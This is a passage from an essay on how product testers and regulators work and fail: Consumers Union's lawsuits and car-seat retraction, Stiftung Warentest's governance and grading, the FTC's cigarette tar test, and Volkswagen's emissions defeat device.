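The judge had treated Bose as a public figure, so under American free-speech law it had to prove *actual malice* by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. An appeals court overturned the award for lack of such proof, and in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed with that result. The reviewer had tried to explain away his wording in court, but this did not prove that he knew it was wrong when he wrote it.

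The Supreme Court also required *independent review*. Appeals judges normally defer to a trial court on the facts, but in these cases they must examine the whole record and decide for themselves whether it clearly proves actual malice. This gives an honest tester who chooses a word badly some protection from a hostile judge or jury. However, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out that Bose never disputed on appeal that the actual-malice standard applied, so the justices did not settle whether every lawsuit over criticism of a product must meet it.

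The ruling did not stop companies from suing. In January 1996, Consumers Union's anniversary issue referred back to the 1988 test in a picture caption, which stated that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns". Suzuki sued for $60 million that April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*.

In May 2000 the trial judge, Alicemarie Stotler, ruled for Consumers Union without a trial. She found that Suzuki had too little evidence of actual malice, and did not decide whether the test was sound. She added that the organisation had never committed to testing all products the same way regardless of new designs.

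Three appeals judges then took different views. Wallace Tashima held that a court deciding whether to allow a trial must read the evidence in Suzuki's favour, and that a jury could reasonably conclude that Consumers Union had wanted a particular result. He also objected that the organisation had never answered the criticism about the driver's influence. Susan Graber would have allowed a trial over only two statements, one of them the caption. Warren Ferguson dissented because he thought the evidence showed bias at most. The decision to allow a trial stood, two to one. In May 2003, 13 judges of the full court let it stand and 11 signed Kozinski's dissent, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November.

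Tashima was probably right that a jury could have believed Suzuki, but Kozinski was right that litigating the question was expensive. By September 1999 Consumers Union had reportedly spent more than $10 million on this case and a similar one brought by Isuzu, and the two manufacturers had spent more than $25 million. Many smaller testers would have had to give in long before spending that much.

The two sides settled in July 2004 without payment. In the joint statement, printed in The Auto Channel's *Suzuki and Consumers Union Agree to Settle Lawsuit* (2004), Consumers Union accepted that readers might have misunderstood the word "easily". It had used the word to refer to the severe turns on its modified course, not to routine driving. Both sides kept their views of the test, and Consumers Union told its readers that it had retracted nothing. The 1988 article had explained the manoeuvre at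 length, but the 1996 caption omitted the explanation.

### The car-seat retraction

In January 2007 Consumers Union had to withdraw a test completely. It had set out to test infant car seats at the higher speeds NHTSA uses to rate cars, including 38 mph for side impacts. Consumer Reports (2007) announced that most of the seats failed and that one threw its dummy 30 feet across the laboratory. The magazine rated 10 of the 12 seats poor and called for the recall of two.

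The outside laboratory accelerated its test sled to about twice the correct speed. When something hits a stationary car of equal mass from the side and the two move off together, the car reaches half the striking speed, so a 38 mph impact pushes it to about 19 mph. An expert quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2007) gave almost the same figure, 18 or 19 mph. NHTSA's head, Nicole Nason, compared the laboratory's test to a car being struck at 70 to 80 mph and found it "extremely impressive" that any of the seats had held together.

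NHTSA reported, in a statement reprinted by Baby Bargains (2007), that the same seats stayed in their bases when it tested them in conditions representing the speed Consumers Union had claimed. Consumers Union withdrew the report 14 days after making it public, and within two days of NHTSA telling it about the speed. It also withdrew the front-impact results, although nobody had found an error in them, and promised new tests. Consumers Union had argued with NHTSA for years about the method used to test the Samurai, but this time the agency had found that the test was not the one the magazine had described.

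Independent experts then reviewed what had happened and found a series of misjudgements and a misunderstanding with the laboratory. Consumers Union published an account of the error in March, along with stronger procedures, according to The Auto Channel's *Consumer Reports Strengthens its Policies* (2007). It promised to consult outside experts more when designing tests, to check outside laboratories' results and to recheck any finding that conflicted with real-world experience. The last of these might have been enough to catch the error, since a test that most seats on the market fail is worth rechecking.

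Jim Guest, its president, ruled out giving manufacturers prior notice. "We don't have to share our results ahead of time," he told The Honolulu Advertiser. Withholding results protects a tester from pressure, but here it was probably a mistake. A car-seat maker that saw the measurements before publication, as manufacturers do under Stiftung Warentest's rules, would have had good reason to check the speed. The error came to light only after the magazine had gone to print and parents had read that their babies' seats were unsafe. The crash-test protocol that Consumers Union introduced in 2014 did at least have an outside reviewer, the injury specialist Priya Prasad, according to Consumer Reports.

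## Stiftung Warentest in Germany

The German parliament founded Stiftung Warentest in 1964. The state provided part of the funding and industry had seats on the committees, but the foundation itself decided how to test and what grades to give. Consumers Union, by contrast, took its funding from its readers and would not show manufacturers its results in advance.

German business lobbied against creating Stiftung Warentest, at first successfully. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) argued that advertising already gave consumers enough information, according to DW's *German Consumer Watchdog Turns 40* (2004). The foundation could begin work only after Chancellor Konrad Adenauer intervened and two courts ruled in favour of comparative tests. It first tested sewing machines and blenders. The BDI has since come to accept the foundation, and by 2009 its handbook for the industry experts who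 advise it was in its ninth edition.

### Distance from the government

Under Stiftung Warentest's *Satzung* (statutes, 2014), the federal government appoints a seven-member supervisory board, whose members must have no conflicting business interests. The board appoints the executives for terms of up to five years and can dismiss them early only for a serious reason, such as a breach of their duty to be neutral. The government may send a non-voting observer to meetings. A minister therefore could not remove the head of the foundation the way Sinclair Weeks nearly removed Allen Astin from the National Bureau of Standards. The statutes also keep the foundation out of politics by leaving the political representation of consumers to others.

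Money was the weak point. The foundation may not print companies' advertisements, even free of charge, and the government paid an annual grant partly to make up for the lost income. In 2015 the grant came to about €5 million, according to Monocle's *Testing, testing…*. If the government had stopped paying and so endangered the foundation, the supervisory board could have dismissed the executives on that ground too. The grant ended after 2023, by which time the foundation's endowment had grown to €180 million, from €75 million at the start of 2012. Stiftung Warentest reported the following income for that last year:

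| Source of income, 2023 | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Magazine *test* | 23.0 | 35.6% |
| Magazine *Finanztest* | 14.3 | 22.1% |
| Website | 8.3 | 12.9% |
| Investments | 6.9 | 10.7% |
| Licences to advertise with its grades | 5.7 | 8.9% |
| Books | 4.7 | 7.3% |
| Federal grant | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| Other | 1.1 | 1.7% |

Silberer (2016), in *Comparative Product Testing*, describes the foundation as a hybrid of a company and a political institution. Its finances now resemble those of a publisher with large investments. It made €3.7 million in 2023, but would have lost about €3.1 million without its investments. It still depends on readers, as Consumers Union does, and average sales of its main magazine fell from 438,000 copies in 2014 to 312,000 in 2023.

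Manufacturers also pay the foundation, because they need a licence to advertise with its logo. A licence costs between €11,300 for one year and €65,200 for three years including cinema and television. Until 2013 anyone could use the logo without a contract, and some firms advertised with outdated results or put the logo on products the foundation had never tested. The fees now bring in more than ten times as much as the last federal grant. They also give the foundation a reason to award good grades, because companies only buy licences to advertise good results. This incentive is probably weak, because the logo is worth paying for only while consumers trust it. Still, it is odd that the foundation may not print even free advertisements but earns almost 9% of its income from companies whose products it has graded.

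Industry is formally represented on the board of trustees. Business associations nominate six of its 18 members, consumer organisations and trade unions nominate six, and the other six are independent. The executives must tell the trustees about a planned comparative test at least 18 days before a meeting, and the trustees can object. If they do, the executives may bring the plan back to another meeting. If three-quarters of all the trustees object at that meeting, the test can go ahead only with the unanimous consent of the supervisory board.

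Three-quarters of the 18 trustees means 14 votes. Any two of the three groups have only 12 votes between them, so a lasting objection needs at least two votes from every group. Industry cannot block a test of its own products, either alone or with the independent members. On its website, Stiftung Warentest says that the trustees can "veto" projects, which overstates their power.

### The expert advisory board

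The foundation takes suggestions for tests from readers and staff, uses market research, and consults other testing organisations. Cost limits what it can test. A single test costs up to €50,000, according to Monocle, and the foundation could run an expensive test of heat pumps in 2023 only by sharing the work with European partners.

After the trustees discuss a project, staff decide which products are comparable. BDI cites the foundation's example of a washing machine test that might cover only front-loaders that spin at about 1,400 revolutions a minute. Staff then draft the test protocol, and the foundation appoints a *Fachbeirat*, an expert advisory board, to criticise it.

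A Fachbeirat has three to ten unpaid members and usually serves for one test or a group of related tests. It should include at least one person from the consumer side, one from industry and one neutral expert. The trustees propose names, but the foundation chooses the members, and nobody has a right to a seat. Members receive the draft at least two weeks before they meet.

The experts may advise on almost everything, including which part of the market to cover, which qualities matter to buyers, how to measure and weight them, and how the magazine presents the results, but they do not discuss which brands and models to buy for testing. An engineer from a washing-machine company is supposed to speak for the whole trade, not for an employer. The experts must not agree on a common position beforehand, and they must keep the project secret until publication, although they can consult colleagues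 who accept the same duty.

The foundation decides what goes into the final protocol, but it must give written reasons if it departs on a serious point from the majority of the Fachbeirat or from published standards. The protocol and these reasons serve as the minutes of the meeting, and the foundation sends them to the experts and to every manufacturer whose product it plans to test. This makes a dispute like the one over AD-X2 very unlikely, since the product's makers and the National Bureau of Standards could argue for years about an acid limit only because neither side had put it in writing. The foundation must also tell the experts and the manufacturers if it makes an important change to the protocol during testing. Under this rule, Suzuki would have learned about a harder course before publication.

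Industry takes these meetings seriously. BDI's 2011 tip sheet, *Wie berufene Industrieexperten zur Optimierung der Beratung in Fachbeiräten der Stiftung Warentest*, encourages industry experts to recommend suitable laboratories and even to suggest wording for the published results. It also tells them to send their case to the foundation's executives by registered post if they lose an important argument, partly because of what might follow publication, which sounds like preparation for a lawsuit. This may still help the foundation, because it gets the strongest technical objections before it has spent money on the laboratory.

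### Buying, measuring and grading

The foundation buys products anonymously and sends them to outside laboratories. It uses about 200 of these laboratories around the world. It often writes its test specifications to correct for the artificial conditions in which manufacturers test their own goods. For example, the stains that detergent makers use are not much like real dirt, so the foundation gives families clothes to wear and then washes those clothes.

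Laboratory tests can go wrong in unforeseen ways. In 2023 a cordless lawnmower caught fire during a test that simulated ten years of use, destroying the equipment and several other mowers. The magazine published the comparison on time but without durability grades.

Each manufacturer gets the measured data for its own product, along with any details that identify the sample. It can then look for a faulty sample or a laboratory error and ask for a check. It may not exchange data with competitors. This prior notice is based on a German standard and the foundation's own rules. In 2011 a manufacturer could also ask for the finished article one day before the magazine went on sale.

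The grades work like those in German schools, where 1 is the best. A product with a score of up to 1.5 is "very good", up to 2.5 "good", up to 3.5 "satisfactory" and up to 4.5 "sufficient". Anything worse is "unsatisfactory". The overall grade is normally a weighted average, but the foundation can override the weights with a *downgrade rule*. It does this when a product does very badly on a criterion that has a small weight but seriously limits the product's use, and good grades elsewhere would hide the problem.

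A hypothetical child seat scores 1.8 for crash protection, 2.0 for handling and 5.0 for harmful substances, with weights of 50%, 40% and 10%. The weighted average is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.2, which is "good". But if the overall grade cannot be better than an unsatisfactory grade for harmful substances, the seat gets 5.0. With weights alone, harmful substances would need about 87% of the total weight to bring the average to 4.6, where "unsatisfactory" starts, and crash protection would then hardly affect any seat's grade.

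Stiftung Warentest found naphthalene, which probably causes cancer, in an airbag warning label on two Maxi-Cosi child seats. It graded both seats unsatisfactory for harmful substances and therefore unsatisfactory overall. The manufacturer asked a Munich court for an injunction in 2023 and lost, then lost again on appeal.

A downgrade rule is the right tool for a serious hazard, but it makes the whole verdict depend on one measurement. Suppose the invented seat should have scored 2.0 for harmful substances. The error would have moved the weighted average by only 0.3, but under the rule it changes the verdict from good to unsatisfactory. The foundation's procedure is weakest here. If staff think of a new downgrade rule after the Fachbeirat has met, they have to tell the experts and manufacturers only if the rule will affect most of the products in the test or changes the protocol in an important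 way. A late rule that downgrades a single product can therefore go unannounced, even though it would arouse the most suspicion.

### What manufacturers did

The foundation's grades affect manufacturers partly through retailers. A supplier to the supermarket chain Aldi can quickly lose its contract if its product is graded below "good", a spokeswoman for the foundation told DW. She cited a juice company that lost €5 million of business with Aldi after a bad grade. The Spanish brand O-Med, by contrast, reported that its German sales doubled after its olive oil came top in a 2016 test. The foundation and O-Med had reason to publicise these striking cases, so they are weak evidence about the average product. But BDI, which had no interest in flattering the foundation, also reported that retailers considered the foundation's overall grades when buying stock.

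A broader West German research project in the early 1980s studied manufacturers, retailers and consumers separately. Drawing on its findings, Raffée and Fritz (1984), in *The effects of comparative product testing on industry and trade*, concluded that tests substantially influenced how manufacturers and retailers behaved. They were less certain that tests affected the structure and performance of markets, but thought it most likely. They also found some evidence of harm to consumers or competition, which they argued better test procedures could largely prevent. The study is more than 40 years old, and the influence it found does not show that products improved, because a company may respond by tuning its product to the test.

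By 2012, according to The Local's *Firms 'tweak formulas temporarily for ratings'*, a spokeswoman for the foundation was accusing companies such as detergent producers of improving their formulas for a test and changing them back once the results were out. Holger Brackemann, who ran the foundation's testing, had similar concerns about orange juice. Buying products anonymously does not prevent this if the manufacturer improves everything it ships for a few months.

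The spokeswoman and Brackemann named no companies. A recipe can change for innocent reasons, such as a poor orange harvest, and intent would be hard to prove without a company's internal documents. But manufacturers had a clear motive, because a few months of better ingredients could earn them a grade to advertise for years. Some were still advertising with grades from 2008.

The foundation reacted by giving the trustees vaguer advance notice. For example, it told them that it was preparing to test juices, but not which kind. Its statutes also allow it to withhold a project from the trustees entirely if the supervisory board agrees and there is good reason to fear that notice would distort the results. It must then inform them before the magazine's editorial deadline. The foundation can less easily withhold details from the Fachbeirat, whose members need to know which product is being tested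 to give useful advice.

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations wanted more frequent tests and random sampling. The licence system introduced in 2013 partly met this demand. Licences normally last one or two years, and the foundation buys and retests some of the products advertised with its logo. In 2022 it found a change serious enough to end one contract. In 2023 it retested 72 products and found nothing to object to.

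That is encouraging, but 72 products cannot rule out a small amount of cheating. If 4% of licensed products had become worse, a random sample of 72 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The retests also cover only companies that have bought a licence and know that the foundation may check, so they would not include a manufacturer that wanted the good grade only to win a supermarket contract.

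### The freedom to grade

In November 1969 the foundation's magazine published a comparison of ski safety bindings, and a leading German manufacturer sued. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, decided the case in December 1975, and its ruling still sets the basic rules for product tests. A test must be neutral, expert and objective. The court understood objectivity as an honest effort to be right, so a test can meet this requirement even if its result is wrong. The court also expected a fair procedure.

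A tester that meets these conditions has wide discretion over its methods, choice of products and presentation. According to the passages that BDI quotes, it goes too far if it deliberately misjudges or distorts, makes false statements, picks the products one-sidedly, or uses methods or reaches conclusions that are no longer arguable. In a 1987 case about a garden shredder, the same court confirmed that the foundation could hold a product to stricter requirements than the official standard. Courts still apply the 1975 test, as in a Bavarian ruling published by Gesetze Bayern (2023), which dismissed a company's claim over a product comparison.

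This protects opinions much better than statements of fact. In late 2013 the foundation gave Ritter Sport's whole-hazelnut chocolate the lowest grade because the label promised natural flavouring, but the foundation wrote that one flavouring, piperonal, had been made chemically. Its laboratory had found piperonal in the chocolate but had not established how the supplier made it, so the foundation had inferred that the process was chemical. A Munich court prohibited the claim in January 2014, and the higher regional court upheld the ban that September, because readers would take the inference for something the foundation had proved.

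The foundation might have avoided the case by saying only that it had found piperonal and doubted that it came from a natural source. But the lowest grade would then have been much harder to justify, because the verdict on the whole bar rested on the source of the piperonal, the one point the foundation could not prove.

For decades the foundation's mistakes led to embarrassment and legal fees, but it paid no damages. Its head said in 2004 that it had never had to pay compensation, and according to a BDI tip sheet, no final judgment had ever ordered it to. A dispute over a smoke detector may have ended that record. In January 2021 the foundation's magazine graded a Pyrexx detector unsatisfactory. Pyrexx failed to get an interim injunction and then sued in Frankfurt. A court-appointed expert and other experts the foundation consulted concluded that the test conditions had put the detector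 at a disadvantage. The foundation withdrew the grade in February 2024.

The Frankfurt Higher Regional Court has since held the foundation liable in principle for the consequences of the flawed test, according to Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026). MTR Legal's *Frankfurt Higher Regional Court* explains that the decision depended on the reliability of the test procedure, not on whether anyone may publish such verdicts. A company in Bose's position would have lost in the United States on these facts unless it could prove actual malice. German law seems to require more care from testers. That is reasonable for a body whose deputy head of testing says that either of its two lowest grades makes a product "unmarketable". However, it may also make the foundation more reluctant to give those grades when the evidence is good but imperfect, which would hurt buyers.

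In the ski-binding case, the court treated the foundation as a speaker with a right to its opinion. A government ministry has no such right under the German constitution, so a different rule applies when the state itself names products. The Federal Constitutional Court set out that rule in June 2002, in a case that went back to 1985. Wine on sale in West Germany that year was found to contain diethylene glycol, a toxic solvent that some producers had used to make their wine taste sweeter and fuller. The federal health ministry published a list of the affected wines and their bottlers, and some of the bottlers complained that this violated their freedom to do business.

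The court rejected their complaints. It held that the government may publish information that affects a market, including names, if the matter falls within its responsibilities and the information is accurate and objectively presented. The government may also publish before it is certain of the facts, provided it has investigated as carefully as the circumstances allow, the public has an interest in knowing, and it points out what remains uncertain. If the information later proves wrong and still matters to the market, the government must correct it.

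The court went further than it needed to when it held that accurate information of this kind does not interfere with a company's freedom to do business at all, since the list could drive away a bottler's customers. The conditions are sensible, and they would suit the British and American AI institutes, which are part of their governments and so are more like the wine ministry than Stiftung Warentest. The ministry was also careful to note on the list that the findings applied only to the wine examined, and that the same bottler might have sold uncontaminated wine under the same label.

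## Cigarettes and diesel cars designed for the official test

The detergent makers allegedly improved their formulas for Stiftung Warentest and changed them back once the results were out. American cigarette makers had no need to change their products back, because they developed cigarettes that scored well on the official test but still gave most smokers about as much tar as before. The government supported the test for four decades. Volkswagen later sold diesel cars that controlled their exhaust properly only when the software detected a test.

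### The tar derby

In the early 1950s researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, and cigarette makers competed to advertise low tar in what became known as the "tar derby" (Peeler, *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*). Tar is the particulate matter in smoke, minus the water and nicotine. There was no standard way to measure it, so nobody could compare the companies' figures. In 1955 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, told companies to make no tar claims without competent scientific proof. The companies kept making tar claims, and in 1960 the FTC got the industry to agree to stop advertising tar and nicotine altogether.

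That left smokers with no figures. By 1966 the Public Health Service believed that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine were probably less harmful, but people who could not quit had no way to identify them. In March of that year the FTC told manufacturers that they could advertise tar and nicotine figures after all, provided they used a single method and made no health claims. It opened its own laboratory the following year. A uniform test improved on the tar derby because no company could choose a method that made its own brand look better, other laboratories could repeat the measurements, and the public could follow the figures from year to year.

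In 1970 the FTC proposed a rule requiring cigarette companies to print the figures in every advertisement. Five major manufacturers and three small ones quickly agreed to do so voluntarily, and the FTC suspended its proposal. The figures then appeared in advertising across the country, although no regulation required them.

### Stopwatches and ashtrays

The FTC's machine held 20 cigarettes. It drew a two-second, 35 ml puff from each one every minute until the butt was 23 mm long. If the overwrap, the paper band around the filter, was long, the machine stopped 3 mm before reaching it. At the stopping point, the cigarette burned through a string, which tripped a switch. A pad caught the particles in the smoke, and the staff weighed the pad and subtracted the water and nicotine to get the tar.

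The sampling was excellent. Buyers collected two packs of each variety in each of 50 places around the country, and the laboratory smoked 100 cigarettes picked at random.

The choice of puff rested on much less evidence. Pillsbury, in *Review of the Federal Trade Commission Method for Determining Cigarette Tar*, describes asking the protocol's author, a government tobacco chemist named Ogg, where the numbers came from. Ogg had watched smokers on trains and in meetings, with a stopwatch in his pocket. One man lit a cigarette, turned to his newspaper and never took another puff, while another smoked furiously through an argument. Ogg decided that there was no average smoker and chose values that seemed reasonable. He set the butt length by averaging butts collected from ashtrays in hotels, restaurants and offices.

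Researchers at the American Tobacco Company had published the same puff in 1936 and called their choice arbitrary. A scientist who talked to two of them in 1953 recalled that they had gone to parties in Richmond, Virginia, and watched their friends smoke.

The FTC announced in 1967 that the test was meant to show how much tar a cigarette produced when a machine smoked it in the prescribed way, not how much any person inhaled. The figures were supposed to be relative, so smokers would get half as much tar from a 10 mg cigarette as from a 20 mg one if they smoked both the same way.

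The published tables named every variety and gave its length, pack type, tar and nicotine, and whether it had a filter. From 1980 they also gave carbon monoxide. The FTC's *Tar, Nicotine, and Carbon Monoxide of the Smoke of 1206 Varieties* (1997) covered cigarettes sold in 1994. Tar ranged from less than 0.5 mg for hard packs of Carlton and Now to 27 mg for unfiltered Bristol and Commander. Bristol also came in a 1 mg version, so the brand name alone was a poor guide to tar.

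The figures looked more precise than was useful. British tables carried a footnote telling readers to ignore differences of 2 mg, but the FTC offered no such advice. A single milligram could matter commercially, because by convention only cigarettes with 15 mg or less counted as "low tar".

### Holes in the filter

Cigarette makers could lower the reading in many ways. The machine puffed once a minute, so a faster-burning cigarette got fewer puffs. A longer overwrap made the machine stop earlier, leaving tobacco underneath that a person could still smoke. The most important change was filter ventilation, which *Cigarette Design* (Kozlowski, O'Connor and Sweeney, 2001) explains in detail.

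A ventilated filter has one or more rings of tiny holes, usually 11 to 15 mm from the mouth end. When the machine draws its 35 ml puff, part of it is fresh air from the holes. If 40% of the puff is air, the machine collects 21 ml of smoke instead of 35. Each puff then burns less tobacco, so the cigarette would last longer and the machine would take more puffs, but manufacturers could prevent this by making the cigarette burn faster between puffs. In a sample of 32 American brands, the share of air ranged from 0% to 83%.

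The tobacco itself changed much less. Brands with the lowest nicotine rating, 0.1 mg, contained between 8.7 and 11.2 mg of nicotine in the unburned cigarette, compared with an American average of 10.2 mg.

Most smokers want nicotine, and when they get less of it they tend to smoke harder, which researchers call *compensation*. Tar and nicotine come out of a cigarette in a fairly fixed ratio, so a smoker who makes up the missing nicotine also inhales the missing tar. The easiest way to compensate is to take a bigger puff. If a fraction *d* of each puff is air, a puff of volume *V* contains *V*(1 − *d*) of smoke. To get as much smoke as from an undiluted 35 ml puff, the smoker has to draw 35/(1 − *d*) ml.

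| Cigarette | Air in each puff | Puff needed to match 35 ml undiluted |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 13% | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Light | 23% | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Light 100 | 40% | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

A 45 ml puff is quite ordinary. Across 32 studies, smokers took puffs of 43 ml on average and paused for about 34 seconds between them, whereas the machine paused for 58. Smokers therefore drew about twice as much per minute as the machine did. The table probably overstates the effort needed, because the share of air from the holes falls when someone draws faster. The holes also make a cigarette easier to draw on.

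Hardly anyone can take a 206 ml puff, so Carlton smokers had to take more puffs, smoke more cigarettes or cover the holes with their lips or fingers instead. Most smokers did not know the holes were there. When researchers taped over all the holes on a cigarette rated at about 4 mg of tar, its machine reading rose from 4.4 to 12.6 mg.

Studies disagree about how often smokers covered the holes. Independent researchers judged from the stains on discarded filters that more than half of the light and ultra-light cigarettes they collected had been at least partly blocked. An industry study that looked for traces of saliva found at least partial coverage on only 15% of 900 British cigarette butts, though this method misses holes covered by fingers. Blocking may not have mattered much for the best-selling light cigarette, the Marlboro Light, because it made no measurable difference to smokers'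 carbon monoxide levels, although it raised them substantially for 1 mg brands. Smokers of ordinary lights probably got most of their extra smoke by taking bigger and more frequent puffs.

Cigarette companies knew that smokers could take in far more than the official test measured. Two smokers in separate Philip Morris studies each drew nearly 1,400 ml of smoke from a Carlton, almost five times the volume predicted from the official test. Industry scientists called a cigarette *elastic* if it gave low readings on the machine but could give a smoker much more. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001), manufacturers designed elastic cigarettes because they had found that smokers abandoned brands that really delivered less nicotine. A 1975 Philip Morris memo reported that smokers got the same tar and nicotine from light cigarettes as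 from regular ones.

An experiment at R.J. Reynolds in 1994 also weakens the FTC's more modest claim that its figures were good for comparisons. Two cigarettes, one with holes in the filter and one with slots, both gave 0.11 mg of nicotine on the official test. When the company set the machine to take 50 ml puffs every 30 seconds, the cigarette with holes gave 0.53 mg and the one with slots gave 0.67 mg, about a quarter more. The difference did not appear with another tobacco blend, so this may not have happened often, but a ranking made with one size of puff does not necessarily hold for another.

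The official figures showed great progress. Sales-weighted average tar fell from 21.6 mg in 1968 to 12.0 mg in 1997. Only 2% of cigarettes had readings of 15 mg or less in 1968, but over 85% of those sold did by 2008, according to the FTC's July notice in the Federal Register (2008).

### The Barclay dispute

Other cigarette companies objected to a rival's low reading only when it was lower than their own. In January 1981 Brown & Williamson launched Barclay nationally as a 1 mg cigarette, and within six months it had more than 1% of the American market. Grooves in its filter carried air straight to the smoker's mouth. Smokers' lips closed these grooves, which stayed open in the testing machine's holder.

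R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris complained to the FTC, which collected evidence from all the major manufacturers and hired three consultants. Bork (1985), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*, records that all three found Barclay's rating too low, with estimates from 3 to 7 mg. Brown & Williamson submitted measurements of smokers' blood that it said supported the 1 mg rating. In June 1982 the FTC announced that its test did not measure Barclay accurately.

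Brown & Williamson sued to stop the FTC from publishing this, and lost. It kept advertising Barclay as a 1 mg cigarette, but the small print now cited "a recognized method" instead of the FTC's. The FTC then sued, and the company argued that all tar figures were unreliable because smokers compensated, and that the FTC's own system was therefore deceptive. The trial judge thought this raised serious questions, but he found the ratings of some use and banned the 1 mg claim.

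The appeals court agreed that the claim was deceptive. Bork wrote that a tar figure is meaningful to consumers only in comparison with other figures, so a small disclaimer could not fix the claim. However, the court narrowed the ban so that Brown & Williamson could advertise results from a different test if it gave enough information about competing brands to prevent confusion. In 1986 the FTC accepted ratings of 3 mg and 5 mg for two versions of Barclay with a new filter.

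Brown & Williamson was largely right about the test, though wrong about Barclay. Its defence is less respectable because it already knew about the problem. In December 1978 the filter's inventor had written to colleagues that people seemed to get much more from the cigarette than the machine measured. Some of the company's rivals had also looked into making a similar filter before they complained. The FTC corrected the rating for Barclay, whose yield varied unusually widely with how it was smoked, but kept the same test for all other cigarettes.

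### Why correction took four decades

The FTC had an earlier chance to look at how people really smoked. In 1977 Lorillard asked it to push cigarettes less deeply into the machine, because the holder covered some brands' ventilation holes and raised their readings. The FTC invited comments, including on whether smokers covered the holes. None of the seven companies that replied addressed whether a new depth would be closer to real smoking. The FTC kept the old depth, partly because a change would have broken the continuity of its figures.

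In 1983, prompted by Barclay, the FTC asked directly about compensation. The American Lung Association and the American Cancer Society wanted research into what smokers took in, followed by tests under a range of realistic conditions. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and American Brands answered that compensation had nothing to do with the test method. Another proposal was to replace exact figures with broad bands such as "low" and "medium". Philip Morris and American Brands objected that brands would then cluster at the top of each band. The objection was reasonable, but the exact figures had problems too, and the FTC made no changes.

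In 1987 the FTC closed its laboratory, chiefly to save money. The cigarette industry's Tobacco Institute Testing Laboratory took over most of the testing, using the same protocol. Pillsbury, who had run the FTC's laboratory, inspected the new one without warning and checked its data. The manufacturers tested their own generic and less widely available brands, and the FTC did not monitor those tests directly. Industry control of the testing probably made little difference, because honest readings already served the industry well and it did not need to falsify them.

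The National Cancer Institute held a conference on the test in 1994 at the FTC's request, and the experts there recommended changes. The FTC proposed some in 1997. Cigarette companies defended the existing test, and public health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader scientific review, which the FTC requested in 1998.

That review became the National Cancer Institute's 2001 monograph. It concluded that smokers could not use the official figures to judge how much tar they would get or how brands compared. Smokers of brands with very different ratings had similar blood levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Many smokers had switched to light cigarettes instead of quitting.

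The evidence on disease had been more confusing. Studies from the late 1960s and 1970s found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes, which was one reason the FTC kept the test in the 1980s. But these smokers may have been more concerned about their health and more likely to quit. *Illusion of filtration* also points out that past studies did not adjust for the amount of tobacco in each cigarette. If low-tar cigarettes had been much safer, national lung cancer rates should have fallen as people switched. The monograph found that changes in how many people smoked could explain the trends in those rates without any benefit from cigarette design.

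The FTC took another seven years to act. In July 2008 it proposed withdrawing its 1966 guidance. Of the 36 comments it received, 27 supported the proposal and seven, including those from the four major domestic manufacturers, opposed it. Philip Morris warned of a new tar derby. The FTC voted 4–0 to withdraw the guidance, effective 26 November. According to the final notice in the Federal Register (2008), companies could still publish tar figures if these were truthful and not misleading, but could no longer suggest that the FTC endorsed the method.

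The FTC could legally have acted sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Trade Commission Guidance Regarding Tar and Nicotine Yields in Cigarettes* (2008) explains that the guidance began as a press release, which the FTC could have withdrawn without even publishing a notice. In the meantime, the guidance helped the industry in court. The Illinois Supreme Court relied partly on it when it held that Philip Morris was not liable under a state fraud law for labelling cigarettes as light and low in tar, although no government body had ever defined "light".

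The FTC's original disclaimer probably did a lot of harm. Because the FTC had never claimed that the test copied human smoking, evidence about how people smoked never quite counted as a refutation. Yet smokers used the figures to judge what they would inhale, and had no other reason to want them. FTC commissioner Jon Leibowitz also blamed the manufacturers, whose research on compensation had never reached the agency. His criticism is fair, but the FTC was asking the right questions by 1983.

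The FTC also lacked the scientific expertise to design a replacement, and for years it looked to the health agencies for one. No replacement had appeared by 2008, when the FTC withdrew its support for the test anyway. It could have done so much earlier. Keeping the test was defensible in the early 1980s, when the studies of disease still seemed encouraging, but it was much harder to defend after the 1994 conference and impossible to defend after 2001.

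### Volkswagen's defeat device

Car regulators faced a similar difficulty because they also measured a product on a machine in a laboratory. The car's driven wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds and instruments analyse the exhaust. The schedule is public so that every manufacturer faces the same test.

Volkswagen's engineers exploited this predictability. The software in its diesel cars monitored the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car tested on rollers can complete the whole test with its steering wheel almost still, which rarely happens on a road. When the readings matched the official test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it switched to settings that let out far more nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. Depending on the model, running the controls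 fully would have used more fuel, worn out parts or used up a fluid that someone had to refill. Such a feature is a *defeat device* under American law, which forbids it.

Engineers at West Virginia University found the problem by testing three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the tests. The engineers reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the laboratory test on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to attribute the Volkswagens' results to the instruments or the roads.

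Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found emissions were still too high. The company admitted the defeat device in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its diesel models for the following year. The US Environmental Protection Agency said emissions were up to 40 times the limit. At first count, nearly 500,000 cars in the United States had the software, out of about 11 million worldwide.

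### Fuel figures and road tests in Europe

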